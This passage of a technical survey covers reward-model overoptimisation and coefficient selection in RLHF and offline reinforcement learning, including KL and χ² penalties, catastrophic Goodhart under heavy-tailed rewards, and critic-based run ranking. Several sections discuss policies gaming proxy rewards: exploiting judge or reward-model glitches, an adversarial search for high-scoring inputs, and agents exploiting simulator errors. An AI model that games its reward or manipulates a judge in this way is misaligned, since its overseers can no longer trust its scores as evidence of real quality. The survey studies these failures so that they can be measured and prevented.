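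### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs, but varied it in one set, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early.

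If that holds in general, a single run with saved checkpoints can do most of what a sweep over β does, with less compute. Someone still has to choose the checkpoint, though, and choosing by proxy reward would always select the latest one.

At a given KL divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no higher gold scores. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the penalised objective favours policies that get the most proxy reward per nat of KL. Anyone who compares runs at equal KL, as the previous section recommended, and selects by proxy score would therefore prefer the penalised runs, which in this experiment would bring no gain in gold score.

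Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had seen some evidence of this. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. They do not know why this indirect limit seemed to produce less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

Later work suggests that the curve of gold reward against KL divergence can change. When Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, longer rounds gave a better trade-off between the two, so gold reward can depend on the path a policy takes during training as well as on its KL divergence.

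### A sweep in which the weakest penalty was best

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a sweep in which a large β was the worst choice, although overoptimisation might seem to make it the safe one. The paper's models wrote short stories, and its reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes which of two stories readers preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller proxy judges learned from the gold judge's verdicts.

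Raychev and colleagues trained policies with online DPO at five values of β. At each step, the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the proxy judge picks one, and DPO moves the policy towards it. They rated the policies with Elo scores, which turn wins and losses into a scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. The gold rating climbed to about 378 for β = 0.1 and to at least 1122 for β = 0.002, a gap at which the second policy would win about 99% of comparisons. Although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01, the smallest value did best, so the optimum may be smaller still. A practitioner who followed the proxy to the smallest β would have chosen the best value in the sweep, while choosing 0.1 out of caution would have given up most of the gain.

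The same paper also reports the opposite case, in which a policy was trained at the default coefficient of 0.02 with a proxy judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The proxy rating looked good in both cases.

The size of the benefit from a small β is less certain than the ratings suggest. The gold judge is a learned model from the same family as the proxies, and they may share its preferences. In a run with a similar judge, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. Few readers would count that as good writing, so part of a high gold rating may come from exploiting the gold judge. The sweep also ran for only about 260 steps, and a β chosen for online DPO can't be carried over to PPO.

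A more accurate reward model did not reliably give a better policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another experiment, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed set produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation. Raychev and colleagues' results count against relying on that, although their two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in how they answered.

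### Errors that slow the gains and errors that reverse them

Whether a smaller β helps depends on how the reward model's errors are related to the true value. Write s = 1/β, u for the true value and r for the proxy reward. The expected true value of the best policy is

E[u] = Σ π_ref·u·exp(s·r) / Σ π_ref·exp(s·r),

and differentiating with respect to s gives

dE[u]/ds = E[u·r] − E[u]·E[r].

The right-hand side is the covariance of the true value and the proxy reward over the trained policy's answers to the prompt. Weakening the penalty slightly therefore helps exactly when, among the answers the policy now gives, those with higher rewards tend to be better. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.86 under the reference policy, 0.15 at β = 1 and −0.76 at β = 0.5. The true value peaks where the correlation crosses zero. Finding that point requires true values for some of the trained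 policy's answers, which the proxy cannot supply.

Now suppose r = u + e, where the error e is pure noise, independent of u under the reference policy. Then exp(r/β) is exp(u/β) times exp(e/β), and because these factors are independent, the policy moves towards valuable answers as much as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. It also moves towards answers with positive errors, which adds KL divergence and inflates the proxy reward without changing the true value. If u and e are normal with variances 0.64 and 0.36, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the proxy gain from 2 to 4 and the true gain from 1.28 to 2.56. The true gain is 64% of the proxy gain at every β, so the smallest β is best, and choosing by the proxy does no harm apart from inflating the score.

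Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The term comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who also describe three other kinds. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which the relation between score and quality no longer holds. Longer answers may be better within the training data, for example, but stop being better beyond a certain length. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without causing it. Making an answer longer does not make it informative, for example, even though informative answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their curves may not hold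 for models that can.

Independent normal noise cannot make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises, so the fall in their experiments must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with b. Regressional Goodhart shows up as a value of a below the slope of the proxy score. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

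Under the formula for reinforcement learning, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training should raise the gold score. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the new data offset the loss due to b by adding b·d·log k to the score. For the run with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 2.1. Gao and colleagues note that this calculation rests on simplifying assumptions, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

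Noise can do more damage when very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Too much optimisation is useless for the goal under the paper's weak Goodhart's law and harmful under its strong one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, where the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

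Changing the true value of C turns the weak case into the strong one without changing the proxy column. If the value is −5, C is the worst answer, and the policy shifts towards it as β falls. If the value is 0.5, the expected true values at the four coefficients are 0.41, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.54. The smallest β then loses some of the possible gain but still leaves the policy better than the reference.

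### A stopping rule that needs a bound on the error

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a rule that uses only the proxy reward and a bound on how far the proxy can be from the true reward. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. With a single prompt and no later steps, this is the list of answer probabilities. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries, so a reward function is a direction in the space of these lists. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces in that space.

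Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path meets a face, it continues along the part of the proxy's direction that lies within that face. The proxy reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward falls if the new direction points away from it.

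Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case the step makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward, and it lowers the true reward if that angle is more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. The practitioner can measure cos φ, which is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance divided by the most that any direction could give. Training should stop as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ. With θ = 30° the threshold is 0.5, so a step at 50° to the proxy, with a ratio of 0.64, is still safe. With θ = 45° the threshold is 0.71, so training should stop before that step.

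Along a path of steepest ascent, the ratio never rises again once it has fallen, so there is only one stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on such a path, stopping there gives the best guaranteed true reward over all the true rewards within θ of the proxy.

They tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. In each environment they weakened a regularisation term step by step, much as a sweep does. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. With the correct angle, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it also stopped many runs that would have gone on improving. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random networks to 44% in grids with a cliff along one edge. The rule has to stop when any true reward within the angle could fall,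 even though most would still rise.

Setting the angle θ too large only makes the rule stop sooner than it needs to, but setting it too small removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. θ plays the same role as the noise level in the discrepancy principle, and it too must come from a source other than the data being fitted. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from how the reward model was trained and how much data it had, or from a limited number of expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements.

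Those evaluations would have to cover answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives, because the angle weights every possible answer equally. In the three-answer example the angle is 152°, although the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.86 over the reference policy's answers. With an angle that large, there is no guarantee for any step, even though β = 1 would have been a real improvement. Someone who had seen only A and B would have estimated the angle as zero, and the rule would have let training continue all the way to C.

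## When no value of the coefficient gives a good policy

In the three-answer example, a practitioner who could see the true values would have found a good coefficient near 0.88. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a value may not exist, although every sweep assumes one does. If very large reward errors are common enough under the reference policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, with no gain in true value.

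### Light and heavy tails

What counts as "common enough" depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a reward above t falls as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(at)·P(r > t) goes to infinity for every positive a. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed.

The normal distribution is light-tailed, and a power law such as P(r > t) = 1/t² is heavy-tailed. The chance of a reward above 10 is about 8 in 10²⁴ under a standard normal distribution and 1 in 100 under the power law.

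### Large rewards at almost no KL

The central theorem starts from any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution with a mean above M whose KL divergence from the original is below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a threshold t and a number c. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, and scale down everything below t to compensate.
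2. This moves a probability of about c/t from below t to above it, so the mean rises by at least about c.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm is eventually smaller than a·t for any positive a, so the divergence is eventually smaller than a·c.

Because a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at least c.

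With c = 10 and the power law 1/t², rewards above 10,000 have probability 10⁻⁸ under the reference policy. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least 10 to the mean reward (about 20, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000). The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly 0.001 × ln(100,000), or about 0.01 nats. The table compares this with two light tails, where the same change adds about 10.

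| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, tail 1/t² | KL, tail exp(−t) | KL, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by changing each answer's probability according to its reward alone.

If the true value has a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in it. By the earlier formula √(2·KL), a normally distributed true value with standard deviation 1 can gain at most 0.15 at 0.011 nats, and this bound goes to zero as the KL divergence does. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true value barely changes.

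Raising β does not help, because the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. For any policy, another has a larger reward and a smaller penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post that preceded the paper, adds that such a policy would be hard to recognise from its answers, since it nearly always behaves like the reference policy.

### What the failure would look like in a sweep

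A real language model's answers are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them. Its rewards therefore have a maximum, and every β has a best policy. Kwa and colleagues call a bounded reward like this effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. A hypothetical example with a single extreme answer shows how a sweep could fail.

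Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and the reward model scores both kinds correctly. One answer in 100 million is worth 0.5 but sets off a glitch in the reward model and scores 10,000. The best policies are as follows.

| β | Probability of the glitch | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.00015% | 0.000006 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |
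| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.002 | 2.2 | 0.0003 |
| 800 | 0.27% | 0.03 | 27 | 0.0003 |
| 500 | 83% | 14.8 | 8,290 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 100% | 18.4 | 10,000 | 0 |

Without the glitch, β = 1 would have raised the true value by 0.23, but with it no coefficient raises the value by more than 0.0004. A penalty strong enough to suppress the glitch also stops training from making good answers more likely relative to bad ones. By the time the penalty is weak enough to allow that change, the model is producing mostly answers that exploit the glitch.

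A high proxy reward at a low KL divergence, with a true value that stays flat across the whole grid, is the sign that no coefficient will give a good policy. At β = 800, the reward has risen by 27 at a divergence of 0.03 nats. The ordinary answers, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, could have supplied a gain of only about 0.12 at that divergence. In the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, by contrast, the gold score rose at first, so a sweep could find a peak.

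A reader of the blog post objected that rewards this extreme should be easy to catch during training. That is true in the example, where about one answer in 370 scores 10,000 at β = 800, so a log of the highest rewards would show it. In reply, a coauthor changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post, but still worried about future training methods that people cannot inspect so easily. Training may also never find the glitch. It appears on average once in 100 million samples from the reference policy, and until a run finds it, β = 1 would work well.

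### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for r = u + e, where u is the true value and e is the error. If u and e are independent and light-tailed, and u has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The normal case in the previous section, where 64% of every proxy gain was a gain in true value, is an example.

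(The tails have to be somewhat lighter than the definition requires. With an exponential tail like the one in the first table, each unit of reward costs about one nat, so for β below 1 the objective again has no maximum.)

The result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value u is standard normal, and the error e is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when u lies between −1 and 1 but exactly zero otherwise. The reward model is unbiased at every true value and perfect for the best answers. But the highest rewards nearly always come from middling answers with large errors, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large true value. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value as the reward increases, but the limit should be 1, because among those middling answers a higher true value needs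 a smaller error to reach the same reward. With either limit the gain stops growing, whereas it would grow without bound if the error had the same variance for all answers.

Heavy-tailed reward error is a problem even without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of those answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

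### Tests on two reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's but the data did not rule out a light tail.

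A sample of 16,000 answers has a 99.98% chance of missing a glitch that occurs once in 100 million answers. So they also searched directly for inputs that Starling would score highly, using an algorithm first developed to find text that makes chat models misbehave.

The best input it found scored 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for the Llama model's own answers, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under that model. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Its reward would rise very little for that much divergence. The paper gives the gain as 0.02571, but 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) is 0.019. The printed figure would be right if the baseline were −0.3329, so the paper may be missing a minus sign.

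These results suggest that neither reward model has a tail heavy enough for this failure, although a better search might find higher scores. They also make it unlikely that heavy tails explain ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think overoptimisation more likely happens because reward errors depend on the true value. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, had heavier tails than the open models.

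According to the blog post, heavy tails are likely mainly where rewards come from open-ended, real-world outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed. Reinforcement learning agents have exploited errors in physics simulators to reach values thousands of times greater than normal, and a model might persuade a judge to give an enormous score if the scale has no limit.

### Limits of the result

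The main theorem doesn't need independence, but it proves only that bad policies exist. Which policy a run reaches depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. They argue informally that once the reward is large, a policy with limited KL divergence gains more from making its rare extreme answers more extreme than from keeping its ordinary answers good.

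Bounding the reward prevents the failure. In the glitch example, counting every reward above 1 as 1 restores the gain of 0.23 at β = 1. GRPO's usual scaling has a similar effect, because in a group of 16 answers no score can lie more than √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations above the group's mean. But a bound can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose rewards, if clipped, would not reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

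The blog post suggests another remedy, capping how many times more probable training can make any answer. With a cap of 100, the glitch could account for at most one answer in a million and add at most 0.01 to the average reward.

### Penalising χ² instead of KL

Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, it charges little for making a very rare answer thousands of times more common, as long as the answer remains fairly rare. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself:

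χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref − 1].

In the glitch example at β = 800, the KL divergence is 0.03 and the χ² divergence is about 715.

The best policy changes too. Maximising E[r] − (β/2)·χ² multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward, as long as no factor is negative. If some would be, those answers get probability zero and the rest adjust. The factor is now linear in the reward instead of exponential. At β = 1, the good answers go from 50% to 75%, the glitch reaches only 0.01%, and the true value rises by 0.25. Every coefficient from 0.001 to 1 does at least as well, so there are good coefficients for the sweep to find. But if the glitch had scored 100 million, it would have taken nearly all the probability at β = 1.

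Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this kind of penalty. Let Δr and Δu be the changes in average proxy reward and true value from the reference policy, σ_r and σ_u the standard deviations of the two under the reference policy, and ρ their correlation there, which must be positive. Then

Δu/σ_u ≥ (1/ρ)·(Δr/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the true value must have risen. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.86. At β = 1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.14, and the actual gain is 0.17. Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives no guarantee there. At β = 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, and the true value has fallen.

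The theorem also suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with the coefficient set to λ = σ_r·√(1 − ρ²) instead of chosen by a sweep. But estimating ρ requires true values for some of the reference policy's answers. If that sample missed answer C, the estimate would be ρ = 1, so λ would be 0 and there would be no penalty.

The guarantee is also weak at distances typical of RLHF. Since χ² is never less than exp(KL) − 1, a policy at 10 nats has a √χ² of at least 148. With ρ = 0.86, its proxy reward would have to rise by about 76 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

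### Limiting where the policy goes

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often each state and action occurs, instead of changes in the actions chosen at each step. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward is higher when less money is spent on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at every step, with little change in its action probabilities, and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

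They trained policies with several penalties and a range of coefficients, and reported the best true reward for each penalty:

| Environment | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

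In glucose control, none of the tested coefficients for the ordinary KL penalty beat the reference policy, and in the pandemic simulation the improvement was no larger than the variation between seeds. The whole sweep failed in practice in both cases, though nothing suggests that heavy tails were the cause. Most of the improvement in glucose control came from penalising occupancy, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9, close to the χ² result.

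For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment found a small difference between them. The median true reward was 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. In all these comparisons, they chose the best coefficient by true reward, which a practitioner usually cannot do. The χ² penalty seemed to work over a wider range of coefficients, which would help someone who has to guess.

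### Other evidence for stronger penalties

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make a similar argument about learning from a fixed set of preferences. They say KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting, and they change one line of DPO to add a χ² penalty. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the good policy they compare against, but not every policy the model might learn. Their method still takes the preferences as the target, so it addresses errors from having too little data more than errors from biases the labellers share. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as mainly theoretical.

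*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number α that approaches KL as α goes to 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. The paper proves that for any α above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t². Because the limit applies to the proxy reward, it rules out runaway scores but does not guarantee any true gain.

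In their experiments, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to a power of up to 10 while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, training was unstable and higher proxy rewards did not reliably bring higher gold rewards. Divergences with a larger α gave smoother results. However, they kept β at 1 throughout. Raising a score of 3 to the eighth power makes it 6,561, so the same β gave a far weaker penalty relative to the scores. The experiments therefore do not show that a KL penalty would have failed at every coefficient.

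### Whether to restrain the policy or correct the reward

Wang and colleagues object to relying on any KL penalty to make up for a faulty reward model. They call the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and would rather correct the reward. For a suitable coefficient, penalised training is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward within a limited KL distance of the reference policy. Shrinking that distance limits the damage, but the policy still maximises the wrong reward.

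Their own mathematics gives the penalty a little more credit. For every positive s, they show that

E_π|e| ≤ (1/s)·(KL + ln E_ref[exp(s·|e|)]),

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's answers. If the errors have light tails, keeping the KL divergence small therefore does limit the average error. If they have heavy tails, the last term is infinite for every s and the bound is useless, in line with Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

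Wang and colleagues' experiments support improving the reward model where that is possible. They repeated their comparison of training methods with three proxies, which agreed with the gold reward model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs. Overoptimisation was worst with the weakest proxy, and the methods' gold scores differed sharply. The scores were much closer together with the best proxy, so the choice of restraint mattered less. But the middle proxy was accurate because it was trained on 20,000 pairs that the gold model had labelled, and someone who cannot observe the true objective would not have such labels.

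## Ranking runs with a separately fitted estimate in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a log of past decisions, without letting the policy act while it learns. It suits tasks where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, such as choosing medical treatments or controlling robots. Each entry in the log, called a transition, records a state, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next state. The true objective is the new policy's return, the total reward it would collect in the real environment. A reward t steps ahead is usually weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The practitioner can measure the return directly only by deploying the policy, but has to choose among the runs before then.

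In RLHF the reward itself is doubtful. Here the logged rewards are usually sound, but the log does not contain what would have followed the actions nobody took. Most methods fill this gap with a critic, a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. A correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))],

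where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. Training fits the critic to this equation on the logged transitions and moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

Suppose ten actions in a state are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the highest-rated action, which is overrated by 1.54 on average, the same as the best of ten equal runs earlier. The inflated value then enters the target for the preceding state, where picking the highest-rated action adds to the error. With γ = 0.99, the overestimate can build up to about 150. In online training, the policy would try the overrated action, and the lower reward than predicted would correct the critic. Offline training lacks this correction, so most methods penalise departures from the logged behaviour, where the critic has data.

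### Fitting a new critic to a finished policy

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates the return of a policy that has finished training:

1. Freeze the policy π and start with a critic that is zero everywhere.
2. For every logged transition, compute the target r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) with the current critic.
3. Fit a new critic to these targets by regression on s and a.
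4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, once for each time step in the task or until the critic stops changing.
5. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states in the log.

The policy selects certain actions partly because the training critic overrated them. The new critic also makes errors, but the policy was not trained to exploit them. A final test set removes the overstatement in the winner's score for the same reason. The new critic only corrects for errors that the two critics don't share, though. If the log has no example of an action, both critics must extrapolate from the same transitions and may overrate it in the same way.

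### A test on ten tasks

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such estimates rank runs. They used ten simulated tasks: simple control problems, a robot arm that handles objects, and a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom that has to find its way using its own camera. On each task they trained 256 policies, varying the network size, the learning rate, the length of training and the algorithm. The three algorithms learned their critics in the same way but differed in how closely the policy followed the log:

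| Algorithm | What the policy learns to do | Policies per task | Overestimation by the training critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copy the logged actions | 64 | Smallest |
| CRR | Copy them, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly | 128 | Intermediate |
| D4PG | Take whatever action the critic rates highest | 64 | Largest |

Paine and colleagues then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true return, which they used only to judge the rankings.

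The training critics overestimated returns on every task. On the humanoid tasks, their estimates ranked D4PG as the best algorithm when it was the worst. Picking the run with the highest estimate would have been the same mistake as picking the weakest KL penalty because it gives the highest proxy reward.

Refitting with FQE reduced the overestimation for all three algorithms and improved the rankings, although it used the same data as training. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between estimated and true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. It remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, as did the correlation across all three algorithms together. The estimates were therefore least reliable when the algorithm did not keep the policy close to the logged data.

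An invented sweep shows how an estimate can become much more accurate without choosing a better run:

| Penalty | True return | Training critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 55 | 51 |
| Medium | 70 | 90 | 74 |
| Weak | 20 | 300 | 85 |

The new critic cuts the error on the weakly penalised run from 280 to 65, yet that run still comes first.

The figure of 0.9 may partly reflect how much the policies differed. The learning rates varied by a factor of 100 and the layer widths by a factor of 16, so some policies were probably very bad and easy to rank low. Policies from a sweep over neighbouring penalty coefficients would be harder to rank. Paine and colleagues also reported the gap between the best of all the policies and the best of the five with the highest estimates. That gap was often close to zero for behaviour cloning and CRR, but finding the best of the five would take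 real trials. Because the experiment compared three algorithms, it gives only indirect evidence about changing one coefficient within an algorithm.

Some practitioners still rank runs by the training critic. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a policy to decide when to hold buses at stops, using records of buses running without such control, follows Paine and colleagues' procedure but ranks runs by the critic's average value in the last round of training. This can eliminate runs that learned nothing useful, but it gives little protection against a bad run with a very high estimate, which was the problem on the humanoid tasks.

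### The new estimate has settings of its own

FQE also needs a network size, a learning rate and a number of training steps. Paine and colleagues used default values and found that the number of steps made little difference on the simple control tasks, but they left the general question open. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a chicken-and-egg situation, because tuning the training now requires tuning the evaluation. There is no obvious reason why tuning FQE should be easier than tuning the training.

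*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why choosing between critics by their error on held-out transitions, as in regression, fails when outcomes are random. The obvious measure is the squared temporal-difference error, the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)). It equals the squared error in the Bellman equation plus the variance of the target, and that variance depends on the critic being tested.

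For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a bad state, which then yields a reward of 0, or a good state, which yields 10, with no discounting. The correct critic gives the action a value of 5 and the states values of 0 and 10. A wrong critic also gives the action 5, but gives the states 2.5 and 7.5.

| Critic | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Average |
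|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Wrong | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The wrong critic scores better because it understates the difference in value between the two states, and more held-out data would not change the ranking. Averaging the targets before squaring the error would remove the variance, but that requires several independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which a log rarely contains. A regression can estimate the average, but it has its own settings to choose.

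### Ways to choose between critics

Zhang and Jiang build on BVFT, a method that Xie and Jiang proposed in 2021 for comparing critics in pairs. For critics A and B, it groups the logged transitions on which A's rounded predictions match and B's do too, then averages A's targets within each group. A's error is the distance between its predictions and these averages, and its final score is its largest error against any rival. In the example, the correct critic has an error of zero after averaging, while the wrong one is still off by 2.5 on the second step. The coarseness of the rounding must also be chosen, and Zhang and Jiang do so by minimising the score over a grid of values.

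For policies with unreliable critics, one method runs FQE with several settings on each policy, uses a version of BVFT to pick one of the resulting critics, and ranks the policies by the chosen estimates. On three simulated robots, this did about as well as the best single FQE setting, or better. A slightly better variant combines a critic's score with its average value, but the weight on that value is another coefficient, which was tuned on one of the robots. The method also needs at least one good critic among the candidates, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates.

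*Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) avoids the variance problem by keeping the targets fixed. At each step of fitted Q-evaluation, the method takes the targets produced by one candidate setting and fits them with every candidate setting. The variance is then the same for all settings, so held-out error can compare them as in ordinary regression. A setting's regret is its error minus the lowest error among the candidates, and the method picks the setting with the lowest total regret over all steps. The method has no further settings to tune.

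In the guarantee for Miyaguchi's method, the part of the error bound that depends on sample size shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The experiment was small, with 480 transitions from a simulated inventory problem and eight candidate settings. The method beat most versions of an alternative that required the user to choose a measure of similarity between states. Its advantage was largest for long tasks and for policies unlike the one that generated the data.

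RAMBO, an algorithm that trains policies in a learned simulator, comes with a simpler heuristic of preferring settings whose value estimates stay low and stable during training. This is almost the opposite of picking the highest estimate. A very high or unstable estimate often means that the critic is wrong. Among trustworthy estimates, though, a higher one suggests a better policy, so choosing settings only for their low values could favour a policy that achieves nothing.

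With only three settings to choose from, the heuristic did well on 12 robot-locomotion datasets, where its total score was 786, compared with 826 for choosing by real trials. On six maze datasets, the totals were 38 and 67. Part of the gap may come from overstated trial scores, because the researchers reran the settings the heuristic chose but reported the best of the three trial results without a rerun.

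Recent work has focused on pairwise comparisons. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) introduced LSTD-Tournament, which compares two critics at a time using least squares. According to van der Laan and colleagues, the method's guarantee can weaken when the two critics are nearly proportional or otherwise almost redundant, as critics from neighbouring settings in a sweep may be.

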